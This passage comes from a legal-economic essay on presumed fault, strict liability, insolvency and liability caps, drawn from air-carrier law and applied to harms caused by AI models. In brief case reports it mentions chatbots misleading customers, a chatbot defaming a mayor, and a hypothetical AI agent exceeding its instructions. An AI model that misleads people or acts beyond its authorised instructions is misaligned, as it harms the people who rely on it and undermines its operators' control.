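Gómez also objects to treating presumed fault as a mild form of strict liability. He argues that strict liability suits activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful, while presumed fault suits accidents that seldom happen without carelessness, because such an accident is good evidence of fault. In his view, a legislature therefore has little reason to want both rules for the same activity. But he accepts that the burden can belong on the defendant in a dangerous activity if victims face much higher costs of proof. If nine companies in ten take care and carelessness doubles the risk, as in the example, Hay and Spier's formula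 puts the burden on the company once evidence costs victims more than roughly 4.5 times what it costs the company. A ratio that high is plausible for airlines, which hold most of the evidence.

A company that must prove it took care will also spend more on evidence. *Presumption of Negligence* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2024) lists this spending among the main effects of a presumption. Better records can reveal problems as well as protect the company in court, but the company may also spend on records instead of care. Suppose a company that meets the standard of care could raise its chance of proving it in court from 70 to 90 per cent by spending 3 million on documents. Its expected cost would fall to 32.5 million, less than the 36.65 million it would face if it took more care than the standard requires, so it would spend the money on documents and leave the risk at 5 per cent. Courts can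 prevent this only by looking beyond the documents to the care the company took, as the Ontario courts did with UIA's approved manuals.

### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor or too little insured to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with US$30,000 who may cause US$100,000 of harm. He will treat the accident as a US$30,000 loss, because he cannot lose more than he has. He may therefore take too little care, or take up an activity he should have avoided. He also has less reason to buy insurance, since seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses he would never have to bear.

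In the last row of the worked example, the company can pay at most 200 million. This reduces its expected cost of taking no care to 20 million, a fifth of what it was before. Meeting the standard would cost 20 million for the care alone, plus whatever the company still owed after any accident, so it takes no care.

Shavell shows that as a company's assets fall, its care falls less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care isn't liable, whereas under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely to have to pay. A two-tier rule keeps much of this advantage, as the next table shows for the worked example.

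| Rule | Assets needed before the company meets the standard | Assets needed before it does more |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | 400 million | 667 million |
| Two tiers, proof succeeds 0%, 70% and 90% of the time | 276 million | 839 million |
| Two tiers, perfect proof | 250 million | Never does more |

The two-tier rule is therefore better at getting a company of moderate means to meet the legal standard of care, while strict liability is better at getting a rich company to exceed it. A company with less than 250 million takes no care under any of these rules.

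The advantage of negligence depends on Shavell's assumption that care is effort, which does not reduce the money left to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, companies take more care under strict liability than under negligence. This is because a bankrupt company would have lost the money anyway, so victims in effect bear part of the cost of care. In Shavell's later survey, this discount on care equals the chance of an accident, so it is small when accidents are rare. It changes little in the worked example, where a company with 200 million that pays for care out of its assets faces costs of 20, 26.2 and 33.7 million and still takes no care.

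Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, but only if insurers can see what the company is doing. Suppose the company with 200 million had to insure for the full 1,000 million. If the insurer based the premium on the company's care, the company's costs would return to 100, 38.5 and 36.65 million, and it would take more care than the standard requires. If the insurer could not observe care, it would have to charge the same premium whatever the company did, so the company would save money by doing nothing. It might then take less care than it would uninsured, because without insurance its own assets would be at stake.

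Governments can also require minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out parties whose activities are worthwhile. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of harm, with an expected loss of only US$100,000. An owner willing to pay that US$100,000 should be able to operate, even without several million in the bank. Safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring precautions directly, but the regulator has to know which ones to require.

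### If insolvency limits liability, does a cap matter?

A legal cap on liability might add little, because bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes this argument for the companies that train the most capable AI models, citing American nuclear power as a precedent. He proposes strict liability for catastrophic events, compulsory insurance, and a cap well above what the companies could pay from their own funds. Without a cap, he argues, premiums would be prohibitive. He also expects that a cap far above US$200 billion would probably lead companies to reduce their activity rather than take more care, because spending on safety against very rare disasters responds little to further increases in liability.

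The worked example supports part of this. Under uncapped strict liability, a company with 200 million in assets and no insurance takes no care. If the law capped its liability at 500 million and required it to insure for that sum, at a premium that depended on its care, its costs at the three levels of care would be 50, 45 and 47.5 million. It would meet the standard because that costs it least. A capped rule with insurance can therefore produce more care than an uncapped rule without it.

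But that improvement comes from the insurance, which the law could require without a cap. An insurer can limit its policy to 500 million while the company remains liable for the rest with its own assets. A cap can also reduce care once a company is rich enough to pay more than the cap. With assets of 1,000 million and no cap, the company in the example takes more care than the standard requires, and a cap of 500 million brings it back down to the standard. Shavell finds that, in general, ceilings on damages lead to too little care and too much activity. A company may also grow while its cap stays the same, as the Warsaw cap did for decades.

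Trout's point about activity is also weaker than it appears. Even if greater liability only made companies do less of a dangerous activity, that could still be a gain, because some of the activity they gave up may have been worth less than the harm it was likely to cause.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes the activity as given, but an airline also decides how many flights to operate. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules on both activity and care. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it undertakes too much of the activity. Suppose a new service faced the choices in the worked example and was worth 45 million to the company before the costs in that example. The service should not go ahead, because it would cost society at least 65 million. The company would drop it under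 strict liability, but under two tiers with uncertain proof its cost would be only 36.65 million, so it would proceed. The lower tier reduces this problem only a little here, though it would remove it if every victim's loss were below the threshold.

Research into unknown risks raises a similar difficulty, since a court cannot blame a company for ignoring a danger that nobody had discovered. *Liability for robots II (2021)* proposes making manufacturers liable for robot accidents that happen without anyone's negligence, to give them a reason to invest in safer designs. In the worked example, suppose the company met the standard and could spend 2 million on research that would cut its risk from 5 to 4 per cent. The research would reduce expected harm by 10 million. Under two tiers with perfect proof, the company would save only 1 million in expected damages and would not do the research. If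 its defence failed three times in ten, it would save 3.7 million and go ahead.

The economist Luigi Franzoni draws a different conclusion about risks that science does not yet understand. He finds strict liability better when harms are independent of one another and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the company does. He finds negligence better when the same cause can harm many people at once, as with a design defect. An air crash also harms many people at once, but an airline's accidents are mostly independent, so his result does not clearly support either rule for airlines.

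Trials also cost money. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. Strict liability brings more claims, but each costs less to resolve because nobody has to argue about negligence. For losses just above the Montreal threshold, arguing about negligence would rarely be worth the cost. A passenger with a loss of 160,000 SDR has only 8,120 SDR in the upper tier, too little to justify a trial for either side.

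The formula also assumes that every victim is identified and sues. If only half sued, the company would pay for half the harm, and Shavell shows that doubling the damages would correct the shortfall. Article 29 of the Convention rules out punitive damages, but this matters little in aviation, where it is seldom hard to tell which airline was carrying the victims.

Customers can punish a company even when courts do not. In Shavell's model, if travellers could see exactly how risky each airline was, airlines would take the right amount of care without any liability, because the risky ones would have to charge less. But real passengers know little about how airlines differ, and people on the ground have no say. Deffains and Fluet (2012) study social disapproval as an additional penalty where a company cannot pay or victims cannot easily claim. In the last row of the worked example, the company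 would meet the standard only if an accident cost it more than 130 million in lost reputation. A bankrupt company has no future sales to lose, so the penalty works only if it also falls on the people who run the company.

### Has liability made flying safer?

Flying became much safer during the decades when airlines' liability grew, but regulation and technology were changing too. In the 1970s, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Aircraft, engines and radar also improved, so any effect of liability is hard to separate from these other changes.

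It is hard to tell whether the changes in liability made airlines more careful. After airlines accepted strict liability on American routes in 1966, they could use the same crews and aircraft on other routes under the old terms, so a comparison between routes would show little difference even if the agreement had made those airlines more careful everywhere. The waivers of the 1990s soon covered most of the industry, which left few airlines to compare with the ones that had signed. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a modest effect would be hard to tell from chance.

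Liability may add little to the care taken by pilots, whose own lives are at risk. Shavell suggests that drivers, too, may be careful more from fear of injury than from fear of a lawsuit. Any effect on airlines probably comes through managers on the ground, who set budgets for training and maintenance and decide, as Martynenko did, whether a flight may leave.

Share prices provide some indirect evidence. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney reported in 1989 that investors marked down the shares of American airlines after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. They traced part of the loss to higher insurance premiums, which suggests that insurers respond to carelessness, but falling share prices do not show that airlines became safer. In 1988, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that shareholders lost much less on average than the total harm a crash caused.

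In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the manufacturers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that an aircraft became less likely to have an accident once this exemption covered it, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Airline passengers, by contrast, can do little to prevent a crash. Their main precaution is wearing a seat belt, and Article 20 already reduces compensation for those who ignore the seat belt sign.

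## Who would stand in for the airline, the accident and the passenger when AI causes harm?

The Montreal Convention protects ticket holders. When Air India flight 171 hit buildings in Ahmedabad, the passengers' families had claims under the Convention, but the families of the 19 people killed on the ground had to rely on other law. Many victims of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, could be in the same position as the people on the ground. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients harmed may never have dealt with the company that trained the model.

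### People on the ground

The Rome Convention of 1952 covers damage on the surface caused by aircraft from another member state. LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*, describes the operator's liability as absolute and regardless of fault. In return, the treaty capped what the operator paid according to the aircraft's weight. It also limited compensation for each death or injury to 500,000 gold francs, about US$33,000 at the time. Claimants could exceed the caps only by proving that the operator or its staff meant to cause damage.

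The treaty has 51 parties. The United States and Britain never joined, and Canada, Australia and Nigeria left. British law already made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, without a cap, so joining would have left British victims worse off. A 1978 protocol that raised the caps attracted only 12 states. According to ICAO, the next attempt began in 2000, when Sweden's delegate asked its Legal Committee to review the caps and the treatment of environmental damage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments split the project into one treaty for deliberate attacks and another for everything else, and adopted both in Montreal on 2 May 2009.

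ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009), known as the General Risks Convention, covers everything else and gives third parties a version of the two-tier rule. Under Article 3, the operator is liable "upon condition only" that an aircraft in flight caused the damage. Article 4 limits liability for each event, in ten steps from 750,000 SDR for aircraft of up to 500 kilograms to 700 million SDR for those above 500 tonnes. The limit applies only if the operator proves that the damage was not due to its negligence, or was due solely to someone else's.

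The limit is therefore a threshold, like the one for passengers. ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the General Risks Convention* accurately describes the operator's strict liability as capped, but the operator's total liability is not capped.

| | Passengers' death and injury (1999) | Strangers (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident on board, or while boarding or leaving | Damage caused by an aircraft in flight |
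| Damage covered | Death and bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, some mental injury, property damage, and environmental damage where local law allows |
| Threshold | 151,880 SDR per passenger | 750,000 to 700 million SDR per event |
| Above the threshold | Airline pays unless it disproves negligence | Operator pays unless it disproves negligence |
| Parties in May 2025 | 141 | 12 (not in force) |

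The Boeing 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad weighs up to about 228 tonnes, which puts it in the band with a limit of 500 million SDR. If the treaty had applied, Air India would have been strictly liable for losses on the ground up to that limit. That is about 26 million SDR for each of the 19 deaths on the ground, if there had been no other claims. Air India would almost certainly have had to pay every ground victim in full, even if it had been careful, while a careful airline would owe each passenger's family at most the passenger threshold.

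A limit per event also makes each victim's payment depend on the other victims' claims. Suppose the same aircraft causes 300 million SDR of death and injury damage and 500 million SDR of property damage. An operator that cannot disprove negligence owes all 800 million. An operator that can disprove it owes only 500 million, and Article 5 gives death and injury claims priority. The injured and bereaved therefore receive the full 300 million, and the owners of damaged property share the remaining 200 million, which covers 40 per cent of their losses.

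### Why the 2009 treaty is not in force

The General Risks Convention needs 35 ratifications. It had 12 in May 2025 and had gained none since September 2022, according to ICAO's *Promotion de la ratification des instruments internationaux de droit aérien* (2025). The companion convention on deliberate attacks had 10.

ICAO counts the ratifications but does not explain the shortfall, so any explanation is partly guesswork. States that already impose strict, uncapped liability, as Britain does, would have to accept a limit for careful operators. States that rely on negligence law would have to impose strict liability on their own airlines. The General Risks Convention also lacks the pressure that produced the 1999 Convention, which came after the United States had threatened to leave the old system and airlines had already written the new terms into their tickets. People on the ground have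 no tickets in which airlines could offer such terms, and they are seldom numerous enough to form a lobby. ICAO's *Promotion of the Ratification of International Air Law Instruments* (2024) lists six priority treaties, and the General Risks Convention is not one of them.

The weak take-up suggests that governments feel little urgency about a treaty for strangers when their own law already covers the harm. It does not show that the treaty's two tiers fail for strangers, because no court has ever applied them.

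### The airline

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) draws lessons for AI liability from vaccine, nuclear, financial and environmental regimes, and Trout's proposal follows the rules for nuclear power. Nobody appears to have proposed the Montreal rule for AI. A legislature that wanted to adopt it would first have to decide who would take the airline's place. It could choose the frontier developer that trained the model, the company that builds the model into a product (the deployer), or the user who gives it a task.

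The deployer most closely resembles an airline. An airline sells the service and flies the aircraft, while Boeing or Airbus only supplies it, and victims can easily find the company whose service hurt them. But a three-person start-up can deploy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and one serious accident could leave it unable to pay damages, whereas airlines need a licence and insurance before they can fly.

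The test in Article 1 of the General Risks Convention fits AI better. The operator is whoever makes use of the aircraft, unless the person who granted that use kept control of its navigation. A company that leases out an aircraft with its own crew would therefore normally remain the operator. A frontier developer that runs a model on its own servers is in a similar position, because it trains the model, can see the requests, and can change the model or cut off a customer. However, the deployer chooses the task and what the model can reach, such as a payment system or an email account, so neither has sole control of what the model does.

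Trout would avoid this difficulty by making the developer exclusively liable for catastrophic events. Lawyers call this channelling. He relies on research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than deployers, and that this advantage grows as models become more autonomous or as developers know more about the risks than their customers do. Channelling also reduces litigation, because nobody argues over shares of blame. It lets insurers commit more money because they don't have to hold reserves for several defendants over the same event.

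The nuclear precedent supports channelling liability to one company better than it supports choosing the AI developer as that company. Most nuclear law places liability on the company that runs the power station and protects the company that designed the reactor. In the 1950s, American suppliers refused to build reactors without this protection. By analogy, the AI developer could be the supplier that the law protects. Trout's choice of the developer makes more sense when the developer also runs the model on its own servers, because it is then both designer and operator.

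Exclusive liability also gives everyone else less reason to be careful. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort emergency patients, and having nurses check its decisions would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm. If only the developer can be liable, and it cannot see whether the nurses are checking, the hospital saves $1 million by skipping the checks. The developer could require the checks by contract, but it would need a way to enforce that requirement.

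The Montreal Convention makes the airline pay first but does not shield other parties from lawsuits. The airline pays the family and can then recover from a manufacturer, and the family can also sue the manufacturer directly, as relatives of the Ethiopian Airlines victims did. The General Risks Convention is slightly more protective, since Article 13 shields owners, lessors and financiers who do not operate the aircraft, but not manufacturers. If an AI developer paid first and could then recover from the hospital, victims would have one obvious defendant and the hospital would still have a reason to pay its nurses to check the AI's output. The drawback is a second lawsuit between the developer and the hospital, which Trout's rule would avoid.

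Few people would choose the user to stand in for the airline. Individuals rarely have enough money to pay for serious harm, and they know least about how a model might fail. They should still be liable for their own wrongdoing, but victims need someone else to pay first.

### The passenger

An airline knows from its tickets who can claim and roughly how many claims one accident can produce. A 300-seat aircraft can carry at most 300 passengers, so an insurer can estimate the worst case. An AI model has no comparable limit on the number of people it could harm, which depends on how widely people use it, what it can reach, and what an attacker does with it.

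This makes a threshold per victim risky for a developer. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud two million people of 500 SDR each. Under any threshold close to Montreal's, every loss falls in the lower tier, and the developer owes one billion SDR even if it took every reasonable precaution. With a threshold of 500 million SDR for the whole event, it would owe 500 million regardless of fault and the rest only if it could not disprove negligence. The General Risks Convention's approach is therefore the better starting point for harm to strangers, but it needs a measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and none is as simple as an aircraft's mass.

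Airlines could change passengers' rights by changing the terms of the ticket, which is how they introduced strict liability in 1966. A developer can offer its customers better terms in the same way, but it can't contract with people it cannot identify. It could publicly promise to compensate anyone its model harms, though a company under financial pressure might withdraw that promise for future victims. Strict liability to strangers would probably have to come from legislation.

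Some victims of AI are customers. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in California, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A law modelled on the 1999 treaty would cover customers like him but almost no one else, and a law that protected only non-customers would exclude him.

Victims would also need a court. Article 16 of the General Risks Convention normally requires them to sue in the country where the damage occurred. If it occurred in several member states, they must sue in the country that the aircraft was in or about to leave. An AI failure could cause damage in forty countries at once, and the equivalent of the departure country might be wherever the developer has its servers. The developer would then face one lawsuit instead of forty, but most victims would have to sue abroad. Tran describes an Australian mayor who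 considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but did not go ahead. Even this small case raised questions about which country's law and courts would apply.

### The accident

A crash is clearly an accident, but cases in which nothing obvious went wrong on the flight are harder. The US Supreme Court defined "accident" in one such case, *Air France v. Saks* (1985). Valerie Saks had lost the hearing in one ear after a flight on which the cabin pressure had changed normally. The Court held that an accident is an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, so her own reaction to an ordinary flight did not count.

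The same test would exclude a good deal of harm from AI. If a chatbot gives a user ordinary, accurate information about a medicine and he takes a dangerous dose, a court might find nothing unusual about what the system did. If the chatbot invents a safe dose, the error is external to him, but it may not be "unexpected", because developers warn users that their models make mistakes. A legislature would do better to drop the word and list the events it means to cover.

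Trout makes a start. His rule would apply to a "critical AI occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. He suggests four kinds of criteria:

- the amount of money lost;
- specific technical failures;
- the type of threat, such as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- the people or things affected, such as critical infrastructure.

A monetary threshold is the easiest criterion to apply, but nobody knows the total damage until the claims are filed, so victims may have to sue before they know which rule governs their case. With a list of technical failures, developers would know what to guard against, but the list would soon be out of date. The kind of threat and the target are easier to establish early. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the event could qualify even if engineers restore the supply within minutes, because it easily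 could have been worse. The few people hurt would then be covered by strict liability, and insurers would learn from the near miss.

American nuclear law has a similar trigger, which shows that a high threshold can exclude an event most people would expect it to cover. Plant operators and suppliers lose many of their usual defences if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In 1980 the Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident, the most serious at an American commercial power station, did not qualify. Insurers still paid about US$71 million in claims and legal costs, but victims had to pursue their claims against defendants who kept those defences.

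Trout's trigger also reverses the Montreal order, because it makes liability strict only for the largest events and leaves a single patient harmed by bad advice to ordinary law. His choice suits the aim of preventing disasters. But the argument for strict liability in Montreal's lower tier is that disputing negligence costs too much for a modest claim, and this applies most strongly to that single patient. A legislature could combine the two approaches by using a broad trigger and a threshold for each event, but this would lead to many more claims.

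### Proving that AI caused the harm

Even under the Montreal Convention, passengers must prove that the accident caused their injury, which is easy after a crash. Proving this could be the hardest part of a case involving AI. The patient in the hospital attack would have to show that the attacker used AI, identify the model, and prove that the attack would have failed without it. Tran argues that liability law relies on a simple idea of cause and effect, which opaque models and long chains of companies undermine.

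The last step can defeat a claim even when everyone knows which model the attacker used. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time with it. If an attack with AI succeeds, and nothing else is known, the chance that AI made the difference is one in three. A court that requires proof that AI more likely than not made the difference would reject this claim and every similar one. The developer would pay nothing, although its model caused a third of the harm from these attacks. Courts could instead award each victim a third of their losses, but they would need good estimates of both success rates.

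Evidence from the particular case might be better than averages. A developer that runs its own model can keep records of what users asked and what the model did, but a victim needs a court order to get them. A legislature could require developers to keep and disclose those records, and presume causation against a developer that has lost them. A stronger rule would presume causation whenever the victim shows that the attacker used the developer's model and that the harm was the kind the model could help cause. This goes beyond the Montreal Convention, and it could make a developer pay for crimes that would have happened anyway. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since developers can avoid the presumption by keeping good records.

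If nobody can identify the model that caused the harm, the victim has no one to sue. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug during pregnancy, and could not tell which of many companies had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. This approach works less well for AI because the pills were all alike, whereas one developer's safeguards may be much better than another's, so careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless developers' models.

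### The damage

Article 17 of the Montreal Convention covers death and bodily injury. A direct copy of it would miss much of what worries people about AI and cyberattacks, such as a model emptying a bank account, leaking medical records or deleting a company's files.

The General Risks Convention adds property damage but does not define it. A court would have to decide whether deleted files are property, and American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. Mental injury counts only if it is a recognised psychiatric illness that results from bodily injury or from direct exposure to the likelihood of imminent death or injury. Someone whom a chatbot drove to a mental breakdown would probably recover nothing under either treaty's definitions. Article 3 also requires the damage to be a "direct consequence" of the event, which would exclude many businesses that lost sales because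 a supplier's computers were down.

Courts have long been cautious about purely financial losses, because the losses from one mistake can spread almost without limit. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopped surgeries and grounded flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at US$5.4 billion. No malicious user was involved, and the update contained nothing most people would call frontier AI. An AI model with access to as many computers could do at least as much damage.

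If strict liability covered all such losses, a single event could use up the available money before anyone with an injury reached court. Article 5 of the General Risks Convention partly addresses this by putting claims for death and injury first. A legislature could go further by applying strict liability only to death, injury and physical damage, leaving financial losses in the upper tier. Businesses can insure against lost sales more easily than a family can replace a parent's income. But people who lose their savings to fraud are in a different position from a company that loses a day's trade, so individuals' financial losses might deserve the stricter rule.

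### When software replaces the pilot

A pilot's carelessness counts against the airline, because the pilot is one of its "servants or agents". If software flies the aircraft and makes a mistake that a careful pilot would not have made, it is unclear whether anyone was negligent.

Aviation lawyers have started to discuss pilotless aircraft, but they have mostly not addressed this question. Stovold and Wilson (2026), in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, argue that the Convention regulates carriers, not their technology, so most of it can work unchanged. They expect the difficult disputes to be about how the carrier, the manufacturer, the software developer and any AI provider share responsibility, and they think these disputes may fall outside the Convention. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reached a similar view in its *Aviation autonomy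 final report summary* (2026). It expects the existing system to keep applying to carriers that use autonomous aircraft, but thinks product liability for AI may need more work.

Both are right about the lower tier, which depends only on an accident. The upper tier is less secure. Suppose an airline buys certified software, installs every update and monitors it properly, and the software then flies into a storm that a careful pilot would have avoided. If a pilot had made the same mistake, a passenger with a loss of 1,000,000 SDR would have recovered all of it. With the software, the airline could argue that none of its people did anything wrong and offer 151,880 SDR, about 85 per cent less.

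Courts could avoid this result by treating the software company as the airline's agent, so that its negligence counts against the airline. American courts have disagreed about similar contractors. In *Dazo v. Globe Airport Security Services* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a company screening passengers at an airport was not the airlines' agent, partly because it provided a general service that every airline used. A developer that supplies the same model to thousands of businesses resembles that company. If the developer was careful too, treating it as an agent would not help the passenger.

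Another option is to treat the AI system's act as the company's own. This has precedent in small cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misled about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be careless.

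A statute could make a company liable for an AI system's acts as it is for an employee's. Under the General Risks Convention, an operator is already treated as using an aircraft when its servants or agents use it in the course of their employment, "whether or not within the scope of their authority". The same wording would cover an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. But the court would still have to compare the system's conduct with some standard, and a frontier model may do things, both good and bad, that no employee would do. If every serious error counted as negligence, the upper tier would in effect become strict liability.

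No government seems close to changing the air treaties. Kazakhstan asked ICAO's Assembly in 2025 to study a new agreement on liability for autonomous flights, but Stovold and Wilson report that ICAO did not add it to its legal programme and probably won't take it up before 2028. ICAO lists three papers on pilotless aircraft for its Legal Committee's October 2026 session. The two lawyers say the committee is focusing on how to fit such aircraft into ordinary air traffic.

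### Deliberate misuse

Some of the worst harm from AI could come from people who use a model as a weapon. The companion treaty of 2009, ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, covers strangers harmed by a hijacked aircraft, and its preamble refers to protecting both victims and the industry. The operator would pay up to a limit based on the aircraft's mass, and an international fund would pay up to a further 3 billion SDR. Governments dropped presumed fault for these deliberate attacks, so the operator would pay more than that only if claimants proved that its senior management had acted intentionally or recklessly.

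Exempting airlines from the upper tier of liability may suit hijacking, since governments are responsible for much of airport security. A similar exemption would suit AI misuse less well, because a developer's own safeguards are often the main obstacle between a criminal and the model. It would remove most of the developer's financial reason to improve them.

Under the ordinary Montreal rule, a developer with carelessly weak safeguards would owe the whole loss, as the airline did in the PS752 case, and one with good safeguards would owe damages only up to the lower tier's limit.

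The objection is that even the lower tier makes the developer an insurer against crime, whereas carmakers are not liable when bank robbers escape in their cars. But a developer running a model on its own servers can see what users ask and refuse to help, while a carmaker cannot see where its cars go. That difference justifies some liability, though liability also gives developers a reason to read private conversations more closely, which reduces the privacy of the great majority of users, who have done nothing wrong.

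An AI law would need to treat attacks by governments separately. The General Risks Convention frees the operator from liability if the damage is a direct consequence of armed conflict. If the AI law copied this exemption, a developer facing a large claim would have a strong reason to blame a foreign government, and it might take months to establish who was responsible. The NotPetya malware spread around the world in June 2017, but the American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia's military until February 2018. If the exemption applied, victims would have to pursue a state that was unlikely to pay, as the PS752 families found with Iran.

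### Models that nobody operates

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The developer then has no record of how people use the model and cannot withdraw the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Under the General Risks Convention's test, the operator would be whoever runs the copy, because the developer has not kept control of it. This works when the operator is a company with assets. In Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot spreads false health information, the firm's liability is relatively clear, but whether the American developer is liable remains unsettled. When an anonymous user runs the copy on a rented computer, the victim can neither find nor sue the operator.

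Exclusive developer liability would give that victim a defendant. It would also make the developer pay for any harm anyone caused with the model for as long as copies existed, including harm from versions it had never seen. Insurers could not monitor those uses and would probably charge high premiums or refuse cover, so developers might stop publishing their most capable models. Researchers and small companies that rely on open models would lose a great deal, though victims of a catastrophe might consider that trade-off fair.

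It would be more precise to judge the developer on its decision to publish, the last thing it controls. In the upper tier, the developer would have to prove that it had tested what the model could do, including after someone removed its safeguards, and that publishing it was reasonable given the results. This would leave no one to pay lower-tier compensation when the developer had been careful and the user had disappeared.

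In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on motor insurers funds it, and the insurers pass the cost on to drivers through their premiums. A similar levy on AI companies could compensate people harmed by untraceable models. Developers that kept their models on their own servers would object, with some reason, that they were paying for risks that others had chosen to take.

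## Have lawmakers already tried strict liability or presumed fault for AI?

Since 2020, European lawmakers have proposed both strict liability and presumed fault for AI, while American lawmakers have mostly argued over whether to excuse developers that follow safety rules. Nobody appears to have enacted a rule that applies both kinds of liability to a single AI claim, as the Montreal Convention does to an injured passenger's claim. The closest attempt applied strict liability to some AI systems and presumed fault to others, instead of dividing each loss between the two.

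### The European Parliament's draft of 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a law on liability for AI. Only the Commission can introduce most EU laws, so Parliament attached a complete draft regulation to its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Its members expected most claims to come from people who had no contract with the company running the AI system and often did not know it was operating near them.

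The draft made the operator of an AI system liable. A hospital that ran a diagnostic program would have been a "frontend" operator, because it controlled part of the risk and benefited from the program. A company that kept updating the program and supplying its data would have been a "backend" operator. A patient could have claimed the whole loss from either, without having to choose between developer and deployer, and the two operators could then have divided it according to how much control each had. However, a backend operator that had also made the system, as many frontier developers have, would usually have been liable under product liability law instead.

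Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, even if they proved they had taken care. Their only general defense would have been force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond their control. The Commission would have kept an exhaustive list of high-risk systems and reviewed it at least every six months. The draft also capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses, and required operators to insure for those amounts.

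For every other AI system, the draft presumed the operator was at fault. The operator had to pay unless it proved either that someone had activated the system without its knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it, and regularly installed updates. National law set the amount of compensation, so the draft's caps did not apply.

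The table compares the results with Montreal's, using an airline threshold of roughly €190,000. It assumes that every loss comes from an injury, that national law allows full compensation, and that nobody brings a separate product liability claim.

| Proven loss | Airline proves care | Airline cannot prove care | Listed AI system, with or without care | Other AI system, operator proves care | Other AI system, operator cannot prove care |
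|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One victim, €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | Nothing | €100,000 |
| One victim, €5 million | €190,000 | €5 million | €2 million | Nothing | €5 million |
| 100 victims, €1 million each | €19 million | €100 million | €2 million | Nothing | €100 million |

The draft's worst flaw, shown in the last row, is that the €2 million was a total for everyone hurt by one operation of one system, so 100 victims would have received €20,000 each. The drafters defended the low ceiling by saying it concerned harm to a single person, yet Article 5(2) divided the same sum among several. A careless operator of a dangerous system would also have owed far less than a careless operator of an ordinary one. Article 2(3) preserved claims under contract, product liability and several other laws but did not mention ordinary negligence, so it is unclear whether victims could have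 got past the cap by proving carelessness.

Sorting by type of system fits Gómez's view that strict liability and presumed fault suit different activities, and operators and insurers would have known in advance which rule applied. But somebody has to classify each system before it hurts anyone, which is hard for a frontier model because the same model may draft a birthday poem and adjust a chemical plant's controls. The members partly addressed this by proposing strict liability for an unlisted system that had caused repeated serious incidents, but the first victims would have had to wait until others were harmed. Montreal's split needs no list, because a court only has to measure the loss to know which rule applies.

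The draft also gave more weight to safety compliance than the Ontario courts did after the loss of PS752. Courts were to presume that an operator had taken care in choosing a system if the system was certified, and in maintaining it if the operator had installed all the producer's updates. The Ontario courts made no such presumption for UIA, despite its approved manuals and audit certificate. Parliament was harsher on operators than the Montreal Convention is when the harm came from a deliberate attack. If a hacker interfered with an unlisted system and victims could not trace the hacker, or the hacker had no money, the operator would have had to pay.

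### A presumption about causes, and its withdrawal

In September 2022 the Commission took a more cautious approach and proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have left each country's negligence law in place and helped claimants with evidence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose its records about a high-risk system. If it refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care.

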